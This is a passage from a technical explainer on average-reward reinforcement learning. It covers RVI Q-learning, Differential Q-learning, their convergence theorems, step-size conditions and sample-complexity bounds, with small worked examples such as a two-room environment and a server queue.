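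In the extreme case, the agent never visits the reference pair again. Wan and colleagues tested this in an environment with two states, one of them transient, and a best reward rate of 2. They took the reference pair from the transient state and used a step size of 0.01. Once the agent had left that state, $f(Q)$ stayed fixed below 2. Every step then added $0.01 \times (2 - f(Q))$ to the value of the other state, so that value grew without limit.

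Using the largest entry as the reference doesn't solve the problem. Wan and colleagues changed the delayed reward in the two-choice example from 2 to 10, and RVI Q-learning with this reference did well across a wide range of step sizes. They then gave every step a 2% chance of leading to an extra state with a reward of 100. The largest entry now belonged to a state the agent rarely visited, and the algorithm did well only within a fairly narrow range of step sizes.

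### Differential Q-learning

In 2021, Wan and colleagues returned to a separate estimate of the reward rate, but corrected it with the same error as the table. In Differential Q-learning, the agent computes the TD error

$$\delta = R - \hat r + \max_{a'} Q(S',a') - Q(S,A)$$

and uses it twice:

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\delta, \qquad \hat r \leftarrow \hat r + \eta\alpha\delta.$$

The constant $\eta$ is positive and sets how fast the estimate moves relative to the table.

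Differential Q-learning corrects $\hat r$ almost as R-learning does when the agent takes the best-looking action, but the two methods differ on exploratory steps. R-learning compares the outcome with the value of the *best* action in $S$, so a poor action gives a negative error on average even when every value is correct. Differential Q-learning compares the outcome with the value of the action the agent took. Once the table and $\hat r$ are correct, this error averages zero for every action, so the agent can learn the reward rate from all its steps.

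Here are the same three steps of stay-or-move, again with a table of zeros and $\alpha = 0.2$. The estimate $\hat r$ also starts at zero, and $\eta$ is 0.5.

| Step | TD error | New value of that pair | New $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | $1 - 0 + 0 - 0 = 1$ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Move to room 2 | $0 - 0.1 + 0 - 0 = -0.1$ | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Stay in room 2 | $1 - 0.09 + 0 - 0 = 0.91$ | 0.182 | 0.181 |

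If the agent stays in room 2 for another 20 steps, each step closes a tenth of the gap between $\hat r$ and 1. The estimate rises to 0.90, and the value of staying in room 2 reaches 1.62 instead of 3.36.

RVI Q-learning would have done even better if its reference pair had been staying in room 2, because its estimate would have reached 0.99. But whoever chose the pair would have had to know in advance where the agent would spend its time.

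### The same algorithm in another form

After each of the three steps in the table, $\hat r$ is exactly half the sum of all the entries. The sums are 0.2, 0.18 and 0.362, and the estimates are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.181. The updates maintain this relation, and Wan and colleagues use it to show that Differential Q-learning is a form of RVI Q-learning.

Let $\Sigma_t$ be the sum of all entries after $t$ steps. Each step changes one entry by $\alpha\delta$, so it changes the sum by $\alpha\delta$ too. The same step changes the estimate by $\eta\alpha\delta$, which is $\eta$ times as much. Adding up all the changes since the start gives

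$$\hat r_t - \hat r_0 = \eta\,(\Sigma_t - \Sigma_0),$$

or $\hat r_t = \eta\Sigma_t - c$, where $c = \eta\Sigma_0 - \hat r_0$ depends only on the starting values. Substituting this into the table update gives

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\big[(R + c) - \eta\Sigma_t + \max_{a'} Q(S',a') - Q(S,A)\big].$$

This is the RVI Q-learning update with the reference function $f(Q) = \eta\Sigma_t$, in an environment that adds a constant $c$ to every reward. This changes all reward rates equally, so the best policies stay the same. One can instead leave the rewards unchanged and use the reference function $f(Q) = \eta\Sigma_t - c$.

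Abounadi and colleagues required $f$ to rise by exactly 1 when every entry rises by 1. With $n$ state-action pairs, the same change raises $\eta\Sigma_t$ by $\eta n$, so their proof covers only $\eta = 1/n$, which makes $f$ the mean of the table's entries. Wan and colleagues extended the proof to any positive $\eta$.

The derivation also shows which values the table can approach. In stay-or-move with zero starting values and $\eta = 0.5$, the estimate can settle at 1 only if the entries sum to 2. The entries could be 1 for staying in either room and 0 for moving. They could also be 1.5 for staying in room 1, −0.5 for moving from room 1, and 0.5 for either action in room 2. The agent's experience determines which of the possible tables it approaches.

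Wan and colleagues presented Differential Q-learning in 2021 as an algorithm without a reference function. Their 2024 paper classifies it as a member of the RVI Q-learning family, which fits the derivation better. Its practical advantage is that nobody has to choose a reference pair, because every update to a table entry also changes the estimate $\hat r$. The agent stores $\hat r$ as a single number, so it doesn't have to add up the table. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2025) extends RVI Q-learning to weakly communicating environments where actions take varying amounts of time.

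### Trying every reference pair in a queue

Wan and colleagues tested both algorithms on the ten-server queue described earlier to see how much the reference pair matters in practice. The queue has four customer priorities, eleven possible numbers of free servers and two actions, which gives 88 state-action pairs. They tried each pair as the reference for RVI Q-learning, as well as the mean and the maximum of the table. They ran each setting 30 times for 80,000 steps, with a random action on 10% of steps throughout.

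Both algorithms typically started at about 2.2 per step, the rate for accepting everyone, and levelled off at about 2.6. An agent that never stops exploring can't quite match the best policy's rate of nearly 2.7. The algorithms differed in how fast they improved, which Wan and colleagues measured by the average reward over all 80,000 steps.

Differential Q-learning learned at a similar speed over a broad range of settings. Its best results were roughly equal for different values of $\eta$ from 0.125 to 2, and the same step size was best for all of them. RVI Q-learning also did well with the best reference pairs, but much worse with others. Two good pairs were accepting a customer of priority 8 or 4 when only two servers are free, which happens often under an optimal policy. Two poor pairs involved states with all ten servers free, which the busy queue rarely reaches.

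The mean of the table did moderately well as a reference. By the derivation above, using it is equivalent to Differential Q-learning with $\eta = 1/88$, apart from the effect of the starting values. Each correction moves the estimate 1/88 as much as it moves the table entry. Even the smallest $\eta$ in the experiment, 0.125, moves the estimate 11 times as fast. The results of Differential Q-learning here therefore depend on a suitable $\eta$ as well as on using the whole table.

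Wan and colleagues present the link between visits and learning speed as a conjecture, and an experiment on one small queue can't show how general it is. But the stay-or-move calculation shows how the link works, and the link makes choosing a reference pair circular. In a maze, for example, a good agent most often visits the pairs on the shortest paths to the goal, so anyone who could identify those pairs would already have solved much of the problem. The experiment is good evidence that Differential Q-learning is easier to use, but it doesn't show that Differential Q-learning learns faster than RVI Q-learning with a well-chosen pair.

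### Learning about one policy while following another

All three algorithms learn off-policy: the agent can learn about one policy while a different one, the behaviour policy, chooses its actions. The data could also come from a human expert. The table updates use the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next. An agent in stay-or-move that moves on 5% of its steps earns only 0.95 per step, but it can still learn that the best rate is 1. An on-policy method learns about the policy that generates the data, including its exploration, which is an easier problem. Wan and colleagues note that on-policy methods have convergence guarantees in some settings where the table is too large to store, while the guarantees for finding the best policy off-policy were limited to tables.

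Sometimes the task is only to evaluate a given target policy, which researchers call prediction. The older on-policy method for this, Average Cost TD-learning, estimates the reward rate by averaging the rewards the agent receives. Differential TD-learning, the prediction counterpart of Differential Q-learning, uses the TD error instead. It keeps a value $V(s)$ for each state and updates

$$V(S) \leftarrow V(S) + \alpha\rho\delta, \qquad \hat r \leftarrow \hat r + \eta\alpha\rho\delta, \qquad \delta = R - \hat r + V(S') - V(S).$$

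The ratio $\rho$ is the target policy's probability of taking action $A$ in state $S$ divided by the behaviour policy's. It gives more weight to actions that the behaviour policy takes less often than the target policy does.

Adding the same ratio to Average Cost TD-learning doesn't make it work off-policy, because the ratio corrects how often the agent takes each action but not how often it visits each state. In the two-choice example, suppose the target policy goes left or right with equal probability, which earns 0.3 per step, while the behaviour policy goes left 90% of the time and earns 0.22. With the ratio, Average Cost TD-learning's estimate would settle at 0.14, further from 0.3 than the uncorrected average, because the agent still seldom reaches the state with the reward of 2. In Differential TD-learning, the weighted error averages zero in each state once the values and $\hat r$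 are correct, so it doesn't matter how often the agent visits each one. When Wan and colleagues ran this test, the errors in both the values and the reward rate fell to zero.

The learned values are still off by an unknown constant. The true differential values average zero under the target policy, so an agent that needs them can run a second copy of the algorithm with the learned values as rewards. The "reward rate" it learns is the constant to subtract.

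## When are the learning algorithms guaranteed to converge?

RVI Q-learning and Differential Q-learning both got close to the best policy in the ten-server queue, but they could still fail in other environments. Since Differential Q-learning is a form of RVI Q-learning, one convergence theorem can cover both. Researchers took more than twenty years to extend that theorem to all weakly communicating environments.

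### From unichain to weakly communicating environments

In 2001, Abounadi and colleagues proved convergence for unichain environments in which some state is recurrent under every policy. One example is the version of the two-room environment where the agent can't stay in room 1, so it always returns to room 2. In a unichain environment, the reference function $f$ determines a unique solution of the optimality equation, so the algorithm has only one table to converge to.

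In 2021, Wan, Naik and Sutton dropped the unichain condition but kept the single table. Their result covers weakly communicating environments whose solutions differ only by a constant, such as the two-room environment where staying in room 1 gives a reward of −1 and every other action gives 0. It doesn't cover stay-or-move, where any two room values that differ by at most 1 form a solution. Wan and colleagues removed the restriction on solutions in 2024.

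They also reported gaps in both earlier proofs. Such a proof must first show that the table stays bounded. The 2021 proof used a textbook theorem that assumes boundedness, but did not show that the assumption held. The 2001 proof relied on a statement about boundedness that Vivek Borkar and Sean Meyn had published in 2000 without an explicit proof. Yu, Wan and Sutton supplied the missing argument in *A Note on Stability in Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation without Communication Delays* (2023) and gave more general results in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The earlier conclusions still hold, because the 2024 theorem includes them as special cases.

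### What the theorem guarantees

Let $\bar r_*$ be the best reward rate and $Q_n$ the table after $n$ steps. The algorithm's target is the set of solutions on which the reference function gives the right rate:

$$\mathcal{Q}_f = \{\, q : q \text{ solves the optimality equation and } f(q) = \bar r_* \,\}.$$

If the environment is weakly communicating and the conditions below hold, then with probability 1:

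- the estimate $f(Q_n)$ converges to $\bar r_*$;
- the table $Q_n$ converges to a compact, connected subset of $\mathcal{Q}_f$, which can differ from run to run;
- from some step onwards, every policy that is greedy with respect to $Q_n$ is optimal.

Converging to a set means the distance between the table and the set goes to zero. The table may still keep drifting from one solution to another. A compact set is bounded and includes its boundary, so the table can't drift to infinity. A connected set is in one piece.

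The drift doesn't prevent the policy from eventually becoming optimal. If a table is close enough to a solution, its highest-valued actions are also among the highest-valued in that solution, so they are optimal. Because $\mathcal{Q}_f$ is compact, the same margin of error works for every solution in it, and the table eventually stays within that margin of the set. The theorem gives no bound on when this happens, so an agent can't use it to decide when to stop learning.

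An agent that learns from a single stream of experience eventually stops visiting the transient states, so it can't keep updating their values. Wan and colleagues therefore proved a version of the convergence result that imposes the conditions only on the states the agent can keep visiting. In this version, the reference function must depend on the values of those states. Differential Q-learning meets this requirement automatically, but RVI Q-learning with a reference pair in a transient state doesn't, which is why its values grew without limit in the earlier test.

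### Step sizes and visits

The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum, so the step sizes have to shrink toward zero. A constant step size violates this, and the table keeps fluctuating because the latest outcome always has the same weight. The step sizes themselves must also add up to infinity. Step sizes of $1/n^2$ add up to only about 1.64, so the table can stall before it reaches a solution.

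These two requirements are standard, but average reward needs more. Each state-action pair must have its own clock, which means that its step size depends on how many times the agent has updated that pair. Suppose the agent visits a pair on a share $d$ of its steps and uses a step size of $1/k$ for the pair's $k$th update. After $n$ steps, the pair has had about $dn$ updates, so its step size is $1/(dn)$. Its average movement per step of experience is then

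$$d \times \frac{1}{dn} = \frac{1}{n},$$

which is the same for every pair. Frequent visits and smaller steps cancel out. A single schedule shared by all pairs violates this condition.

The cancellation fails for some shrinking step-size sequences. With steps of $k^{-0.6}$, the average movement is $d^{0.4} n^{-0.6}$, so an often-visited pair still moves faster. The theorem excludes such sequences by requiring that, in the long run, the first half of a pair's updates account for nearly all of the sum of its step sizes. With $1/k$, the first half's share is 95% after a million updates and tends to 100%, whereas with $k^{-0.6}$ it tends to only 76%. Besides $1/k$, the theorem allows $1/(k \log k)$ and $(\log k)/k$.

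The agent must also update every state-action pair on at least some fixed share of its steps. Suppose an agent in stay-or-move explores with probability $1/t$ on step $t$ and otherwise stays. It tries every action infinitely often, but it moves only about seven times in its first million steps, and the share of moves goes to zero. Discounted Q-learning would still converge in this case with suitable step sizes, because its operator is a contraction and it therefore needs only infinitely many updates of each pair.

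Even fixed minimum shares aren't enough with steps of $1/k$, because the updates must also stay balanced over time. Suppose an agent in stay-or-move alternates between blocks of steps where it stays with probability 0.8 and blocks where it stays with probability 0.2, with each block twice as long as the one before. All four state-action pairs get a substantial share of the updates. But over a late block where the agent mostly stays, each "stay" entry accumulates a total step size of about 1.10 and each "move" entry only 0.29. These totals swap in the next block, and the imbalance does not shrink over time.

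A behaviour policy avoids this problem if it eventually stops changing and gives every action a positive probability. An $\epsilon$-greedy agent is less straightforward, since its visits depend on a table that may keep changing. Yu and colleagues point out that with steps of $1/(k\log k)$, the balance condition holds whenever every pair gets a fixed minimum share of updates. An agent with a constant $\epsilon$ guarantees such shares in the part of the environment that it never leaves, so the theorem covers it. However, learning is slow with these steps, which add up to only 3.4 between the second and the millionth update, compared with 13.4 for steps of $1/k$.

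### Following the average update

The proof replaces the noisy updates with a smooth motion. Let $T$ be the operator for state-action values from the optimality equation, without the reward rate:

$$(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

When the steps are small, the noise averages out over many updates. Because the clocks make all entries move at the same speed, the table approximately follows the differential equation

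$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Tx - x - f(x),$$

where $t$ is accumulated step size. The motion stops only where $Tx - x = f(x)$ for every pair, and these tables are exactly the set $\mathcal{Q}_f$.

To show that the table stays bounded, suppose its entries have become enormous. Rewards are then negligible, so the table moves almost as it would if every reward were zero. With zero rewards, the optimality equation for state values is $v(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$. From a state with the lowest value, every action must lead only to lowest-valued states, because otherwise the maximum would be higher, so the agent can't leave this group. From a state with the highest value, some action leads only to highest-valued states, so some policy stays among them forever. In a weakly communicating environment, both groups must include states from the part that the agent never leaves. All of that part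 must lie in the lowest-valued group, so the highest and lowest values are equal.

When all rewards are zero, the only solutions are tables with the same number in every entry. The reference function corrects any rise or fall shared by all entries, so it pulls the entries back when they become very large in magnitude.

The proof uses the weakly communicating condition here to rule out cases like the following. If there were two rooms that the agent couldn't leave, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and a simulator supplied data from both, the algorithm would subtract the same estimate of the average reward in each room. The gap between the rooms' values would then grow forever.

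The last part of the proof compares $x$ with a simpler motion $y$ that starts from the same table but subtracts the true best rate:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = Ty - y - \bar r_*.$$

The operator $T$ never increases the largest difference between two tables. By a result of Borkar and Soumyanatha from 1997, $y$ therefore never moves further from any solution, and it converges to one of them. The two motions subtract different numbers, but each subtracts its number from all entries alike. They therefore differ by a single number $z$, which is the same for every entry. Substituting $x = y + z$ gives

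$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \bar r_* - f(y+z).$$

If $f$ is too low, $z$ rises and raises $f$, and if $f$ is too high, $z$ falls. Since $y$ converges, $z$ settles at the value that makes $f$ equal to $\bar r_*$, and $x$ converges to a table in $\mathcal{Q}_f$.

This argument requires $f$ to rise when every entry rises, but the rise need not be proportional. Yu and colleagues use this to allow more reference functions. For example, if the best rate is known to lie between 0 and 1, $f$ can equal the largest entry in the table while that entry is in this range, and change several times as fast outside it. The agent then corrects implausible estimates more strongly.

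Each smooth motion ends at a single table, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent's table converges to the set of solutions. The remaining noise can keep moving the table from one solution towards another.

### The solution set in stay-or-move

Wan and colleagues checked the theorem on stay-or-move and on a version with a third state, where the agent receives a reward of −5 per step and leaves permanently with probability 0.1 per step. They ran Differential Q-learning with $\eta = 1$, and RVI Q-learning with moving from room 1 as the reference pair. The behaviour policy stayed with probability 0.8, and the step sizes were $1/k$ with separate clocks.

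All entries started at 4 for room 1 and 2 for room 2, a difference of 2, whereas the room values in a solution can differ by at most 1. Each algorithm ran 10 times in each environment, for 20,000 steps per run. All 40 runs ended with room values that solve the optimality equation.

In the two-room version, the reference function adds a constraint on the values. In RVI Q-learning, the value of moving from room 1 must settle at the best rate, 1. This fixes the value of room 2 at 2, while the value of room 1 can settle anywhere from 1 to 3. In Differential Q-learning, the rate estimate equals the sum of the four entries minus 12, their starting sum. This estimate must also settle at 1, so the entries must add up to 13. The two room values therefore add up to 7.5, and each can lie anywhere from 3.25 to 4.25.

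The runs can't show whether the tables had stopped drifting. With a step size of $1/k$ on the $k$th update, an entry that has had $n$ updates needs about $1.7n$ more for the additional step sizes to sum to 1. A slowly drifting table therefore looks almost the same as one that has settled.

Yu and colleagues proved that if the steps are small enough, the table converges to a single solution, which can differ from run to run. With steps of $1/(Ak)$, it converges if $A$ exceeds $2(2 + L)$ and the visit shares settle quickly, as they do under a fixed behaviour policy. Here $L$ is the most that $f$ can change when no entry changes by more than 1. In stay-or-move, $L$ is 1 for a single reference pair and 4 for Differential Q-learning with $\eta = 1$, so $A$ must exceed 6 and 12 respectively. The experiment used $A = 1$, so this result doesn't cover it. Such small steps are also impractical. With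 $A = 6$, an entry with a fixed target would need nearly half a million updates to remove 90% of its initial error.

### One step-size schedule for all pairs

Many implementations use the same step size for every state-action pair. Chen and Nanda proved that this generally leads to the wrong values in one simple form of average-reward Q-learning, which sets the discount factor to 1 and subtracts no reward rate. The Q-values in this algorithm can drift forever, as in undiscounted value iteration, but only their differences matter.

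Suppose all pairs share a step size $\alpha$, and the agent visits the pair $(s,a)$ on a share $d(s,a)$ of its steps. The average change in that entry per step is

$$\alpha\, d(s,a)\big[(TQ)(s,a) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

The differences stop changing when every entry rises at the same speed. For some number $c$, the table then satisfies

$$d(s,a)\big[(TQ)(s,a) - Q(s,a)\big] = c \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

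The optimality equation requires the bracket itself to be the same for every pair. If the visit shares differ, both equations can hold only when the bracket is zero, which means that the best reward rate is zero. Chen and Nanda overlook this case when they state that the two equations never share a solution if the shares differ. Their result also assumes that $T$ is a contraction in the span.

The machine with two repair crews satisfies that assumption. Suppose that when the machine is broken, the agent calls the express crew on 10% of steps and the ordinary crew on the rest. It then spends 54/64 of its steps with the machine running, 9/64 with the ordinary crew and 1/64 with the express crew. In the correct solution, a running machine is worth 1.6 more than a broken one, and the express crew is better than the ordinary crew by 0.04. With a shared schedule, the first difference settles at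 about 5.5 and the express crew looks worse by about 20, so the agent prefers the ordinary crew however long it learns.

The agent tries the express crew a ninth as often as the ordinary crew, so the express crew's bracket must be nine times as large, which lowers its value. A shared schedule penalises rarely tried actions in this way when the best rate is positive. Separate clocks prevent this by cancelling $d(s,a)$. Chen and Nanda describe the cancellation as a hidden form of importance sampling, which reweights the data as though the agent visited all pairs equally often.

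RVI Q-learning and Differential Q-learning subtract an estimate of the reward rate, so their average change with a shared schedule is

$$\alpha\, d(s,a)\big[(TQ)(s,a) - f(Q) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

The table stops changing when this is zero for every pair. Since every $d(s,a)$ is positive, the bracket must then be zero, so any table that has stopped changing solves the optimality equation. The two algorithms therefore can't converge to the wrong target in the way Chen and Nanda describe.

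They might still fail to settle. The convergence proof relies on $f$ pushing all entries equally, whereas with a shared schedule it pushes often-visited entries harder. This can make RVI Q-learning unstable even when the agent has no choices. Suppose it passes through states A and B in one step each, then stays in C for $W$ steps on average before returning to A. The reference pair is the one in A. If $e_A$, $e_B$ and $e_C$ are the errors in the three entries, their average rates of change are proportional to

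$$-2e_A + e_B, \qquad -e_A - e_B + e_C, \qquad -(W-1)e_A - e_C.$$

The errors die out only if $W$ is below 22, according to the standard test for such systems. If $W$ is 50, they oscillate, and each full swing is about 2.5 times as large as the last. An error in the reference entry changes C's value on every step the agent spends in C, but the agent can correct the reference entry only when it returns to A. With separate clocks, the errors die out for every $W$.

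With a shared step size of $1/n$, the first swing would take longer than any practical run. But a constant step size is also a shared schedule, and at 0.001 a swing takes about 100,000 steps.

Differential Q-learning is stable in this loop. Its estimate $\hat r$ changes in proportion to the average TD error over all visits. The value terms in that average cancel because the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, so $\hat r$ moves directly towards the true reward rate. When the agent has choices, the greedy policy usually differs from the behaviour policy, and the value terms no longer cancel. Wan and colleagues left convergence without visit counts as an open problem, and Yu and colleagues still use the counts in their 2025 theorems.

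### Actions that take different amounts of time

In a semi-Markov decision process, an action can take any amount of time, and the agent maximises reward per unit of time. The optimality equation then subtracts the reward rate multiplied by the action's expected duration. Yu and colleagues proved that RVI Q-learning converges in this setting too, if the agent also keeps a running estimate $D(s,a)$ of each action's duration and updates

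$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\left[\frac{R + \max_{a'} Q(S',a') - Q(S,A)}{D(S,A)} - f(Q)\right].$$

Dividing by the duration serves the same purpose as the separate clocks. Without it, the algorithm would have to multiply $f(Q)$ by the duration, and an error in the reward rate would change the entries for long actions more than those for short ones.

The theorem's conclusions are the same as before. It requires a weakly communicating environment in which rewards and durations have finite variances and no action is practically instantaneous. Averaging past durations gives an accurate enough estimate, even for the stronger result about a single solution.

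Wan and colleagues proved convergence for two algorithms used in hierarchical control, where the agent chooses among ready-made routines called options. In their example, an assembly robot would need thousands of small joint movements to position one component, but has far fewer decisions to make if it has options for grasping, moving and placing objects. One algorithm runs each option to its end and treats it as a single long action. The other learns from every step and can update several options at once, so it uses data more efficiently.

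Both theorems require the process at the level of options to be weakly communicating. This depends on the options as well as the underlying environment. For example, stay-or-move is communicating, but if the only option is to stay for a while, the agent can never change rooms.

The second algorithm's theorem also covers TD prediction. If the target policy is the only option, the agent has nothing to choose, and the update becomes that of Differential TD-learning. Differential TD-learning therefore converges if the target policy has a single recurrent class, each state's step size depends on that state's own update count, and the behaviour policy keeps visiting every state and trying every action that the target policy uses. Under these conditions the solution is unique up to a constant, and the table converges to a single solution in each run, even when the data come from another policy.

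### Earning reward while learning

The theorems describe the table in the limit, but not how quickly it gets there or how much reward the agent earns on the way. If the agent reduces exploration towards zero so that it doesn't keep losing reward by exploring, it violates the condition that every pair gets a fixed share of updates. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the table converges, although it may still do so. The conditions also don't specify which actions are worth exploring. Wan and colleagues regard it as an open challenge for RVI Q-learning to choose data that lets the agent learn efficiently while earning reward.

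The proofs also assume a separate entry and count for every state-action pair. A neural network has neither, because one update changes the values of many pairs and the agent may never see the same state twice. Wan and colleagues warn that RVI Q-learning may lose its convergence guarantee under function approximation, and they leave the analysis of that case to future work.

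## How much data do they need?

The convergence theorems guarantee that an agent's greedy policy eventually becomes optimal, but they give no bound on how many steps this takes. A method's sample complexity is the number of transitions it must observe to return, with high probability, a policy whose reward rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best from every starting state. The bounds below assume rewards between 0 and 1 and, unless stated otherwise, omit constants and logarithmic factors.

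### Three ways to collect data

With a simulator, also called a generative model, a learner can choose any state and action and sample the next state any number of times. The machine's owner could sample a thousand outcomes of calling the express crew without waiting for the machine to break down.

Synchronous methods also need a simulator, but use it in a fixed pattern. In each iteration, they draw one next state for every state-action pair and update the whole table at once. One iteration for the ten-server queue, with its 88 pairs, therefore uses 88 samples.

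An agent that learns from a single trajectory sees only the transitions along it, so to get another sample of the express crew, it has to wait for the machine to break. If it then calls the express crew 10% of the time, it gets one such sample every 64 steps on average.

### Span, diameter and mixing time

No bound can depend only on $\varepsilon$ and the number of state-action pairs, because the consequences of an action can take arbitrarily long to appear. Each bound therefore includes some measure of how slow the environment is.

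One measure is the diameter $D$. Another is the span $H$ of an optimal policy's differential values, which is the largest advantage one starting state can have over another under that policy. If several policies are optimal, $H$ refers to a Blackwell-optimal one. The third is the mixing time, which measures how long the starting state keeps affecting where the agent is. A policy's mixing time is the first $t$ at which, from every starting state, the absolute differences between the probability of being in each state after $t$ steps and the long-run share of time spent there add up to at most 1/2. Bounds use $\tau$, the largest mixing time of any deterministic stationary policy.

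Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, restate the known results that $H \le D$ and $H \le 8\tau$, and that $D$ and $\tau$ can each be arbitrarily larger than the other. For the machine with only the ordinary crew, the span is 5/3, the diameter is 10 (the average time until a running machine breaks) and the mixing time is 2. In stay-or-move, the span is 0 and the diameter is 1, but $\tau$ is infinite because an agent that always stays never leaves its starting room. A single periodic policy also makes $\tau$ infinite. The span is finite in every finite MDP, even if transient states make the diameter infinite.

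The span can also be much smaller than the diameter, because it depends on the rewards. In the 11-room corridor where failed attempts send the agent back to room 1, the diameter is 2,046 because room 11 is so hard to reach. If the only reward is 1 per step for waiting in room 1, the agent has no reason to go to room 11. It can walk to room 1 from any room in at most ten steps, so the span is at most 10.

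### Solving a discounted problem instead

Zurek and Chen's method replaces the average-reward problem with a discounted one. To see why this works, recall that the discounted value of a state under an optimal policy is roughly $\bar r_*/(1-\gamma)$ plus a differential value. More precisely, the best discounted value from any state is at least $\bar r_*/(1-\gamma) - H$. Now suppose that a policy $\pi$ comes within $e$ of the best discounted value in every state. Average its discounted values over the states where it spends its time, and multiply by $1-\gamma$. By the averaging identity from the discussion of discounting, the result is the policy's reward rate, so

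$$\bar r_\pi \ge \bar r_* - (1-\gamma)(H + e).$$

If the policy has several recurrent classes, this holds for each of them. The loss is therefore small if $1-\gamma$ is small compared with $\varepsilon/H$, even when $e$ is as large as $H$. Zurek and Chen set $1-\gamma = \varepsilon/(12H)$ and $e = H$. With a span of $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the discount factor is about 0.99992. Discounted values can then be as large as 12,000, but the policy's discounted value only has to be within 10 of the optimal value.

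The algorithm draws the same number of next states for every pair, treats the observed frequencies as the true transition probabilities, and finds the best discounted policy in the resulting model. It first adds a tiny random amount to each reward to break ties. If there are $N$ state-action pairs, the method needs about

$$\frac{N H}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples in a weakly communicating environment. For the example, that is 100,000 per pair.

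The standard bound for discounted problems, $N/((1-\gamma)^3 e^2)$, would give only $NH/\varepsilon^3$, or ten million samples per pair. Zurek and Chen removed a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ by bounding the variance of the total discounted reward more tightly. This total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which only limits its variance to order $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. But in a block of $H$ steps, luck can change the rewards by at most $H$, and the value of the state where the block ends by about as much, so each block adds a variance of order $H^2$. Discounting makes all but about the first $1/(H(1-\gamma))$ blocks negligible. The total variance is therefore of order $H/(1-\gamma)$, which in the example is 120,000 instead of 144 million.

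Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can improve on $NH/\varepsilon^2$ samples in general. A rough calculation for a single action suggests why. Suppose the action leads with probability about $1/H$ to a state that is worse by $H$. To judge the action to within $\varepsilon$, the learner must estimate this probability to within $\varepsilon/H$. After $n$ samples, the estimate's typical error is about $1/\sqrt{Hn}$, which falls to $\varepsilon/H$ when $n = H/\varepsilon^2$.

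In multichain environments, the span isn't enough to bound the number of samples a learner needs. Zurek and Chen give an example where one action gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever, while another gives 1 per step for $T$ steps on average and then nothing. The span is 0, but a learner needs about $T$ samples to see even once that the second action's reward stops. Their bound for this case replaces $H$ with $H + B$, where $B$ is the longest expected time that any policy spends in its transient states.

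### When nobody knows the span

Zurek and Chen's method needs an upper bound on the span to choose the discount factor. They proved that data can't supply one in general. For any number of samples, there are two four-state MDPs that no method can reliably tell apart using that many samples, although one has a span of 1 and the other has an arbitrarily large span.

This can happen when an agent spends very long periods in each of two regions. Suppose each region has two states, one with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0, and the agent is equally likely to be in either state at the next step. It changes region once in a billion steps on average. Both regions earn 0.5 per step, and the span is 1. If one region earned 0.500001 instead, starting there would be worth about 500 more than starting in the other, but detecting the difference would take hundreds of billions of samples.

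The learner can use the diameter instead, since it can estimate the diameter from data and $H$ never exceeds it. In the corridor, this would multiply the data requirement by more than 200. In 2024, Zurek and Chen considered it unclear whether any method could achieve a span-based bound without knowing the span. Lee, Bravo and Cominetti (2025) found one that needs about $NH^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples from a simulator. For a span of 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is a million samples per pair, ten times as many as with a known span.

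Their method uses anchored value iteration, which pulls the values back towards their starting point. At each iteration, it estimates how much the result of applying the operator $T$ has changed since the previous iteration, and adds this to its running estimate. These changes shrink as the iteration settles, so estimating them takes fewer samples than estimating the values afresh. The method can decide when to stop without knowing the span, because it can estimate the span of the residual, which bounds the greedy policy's loss.

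Ordinary Q-learning also doesn't need to be given the span, but it requires more samples. In *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied synchronous discounted Q-learning with a discount factor $\gamma$ that rises towards 1 on a fixed schedule. The algorithm multiplies each reward by $1-\gamma$, so every entry in the table approaches the best reward rate. In weakly communicating environments, about $NH^3/\varepsilon^3$ samples bring all entries within $\varepsilon$ of that rate.

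This estimates the best reward rate but doesn't provide a policy that achieves it. Each entry is roughly the best rate plus $1-\gamma$ times a differential value, so as $\gamma$ rises, the differences between good and bad actions shrink towards zero. A table can be accurate to within $\varepsilon$ everywhere and still rank the actions wrongly. With a slower schedule, Jiao and colleagues obtain a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal from about $NH^5/\varepsilon^5$ samples. For a span of 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two bounds are $10^9$ and $10^{15}$ samples per pair.

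Jiao and colleagues improved on a method by Jin, Gummadi and colleagues (2024), which already raised the discount factor over time to avoid needing prior knowledge. According to Jiao and colleagues, the earlier method has a bound of $N\tau^8/\varepsilon^8$ for finding a policy and requires every policy to have a finite mixing time. If $\tau$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the bound is $10^{24}$ samples per state-action pair.

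If $M$ agents each have a simulator and periodically average their tables, each needs only $1/M$ as many samples as a single agent would. They need about $H/\varepsilon$ rounds of communication, regardless of $M$.

### A 1/n rate for RVI Q-learning

Kar and colleagues proved that synchronous RVI Q-learning converges much faster in weakly communicating environments than earlier theory implied. After $n$ iterations, the greedy policy's expected loss is at most a constant divided by $n$. The best previous bound for this algorithm that did not assume a contraction shrank slightly more slowly than $n^{-1/10}$, so reducing it tenfold required at least $10^{10}$ times as many iterations.

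The operator $T$ needn't bring two tables closer together, so Kar and colleagues rely on linear regularity, their bound from the discussion of planning. Under this bound, a table's distance to the nearest solution is at most a constant $K$ times its residual. They credit GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, with suggesting this property and providing preliminary proofs.

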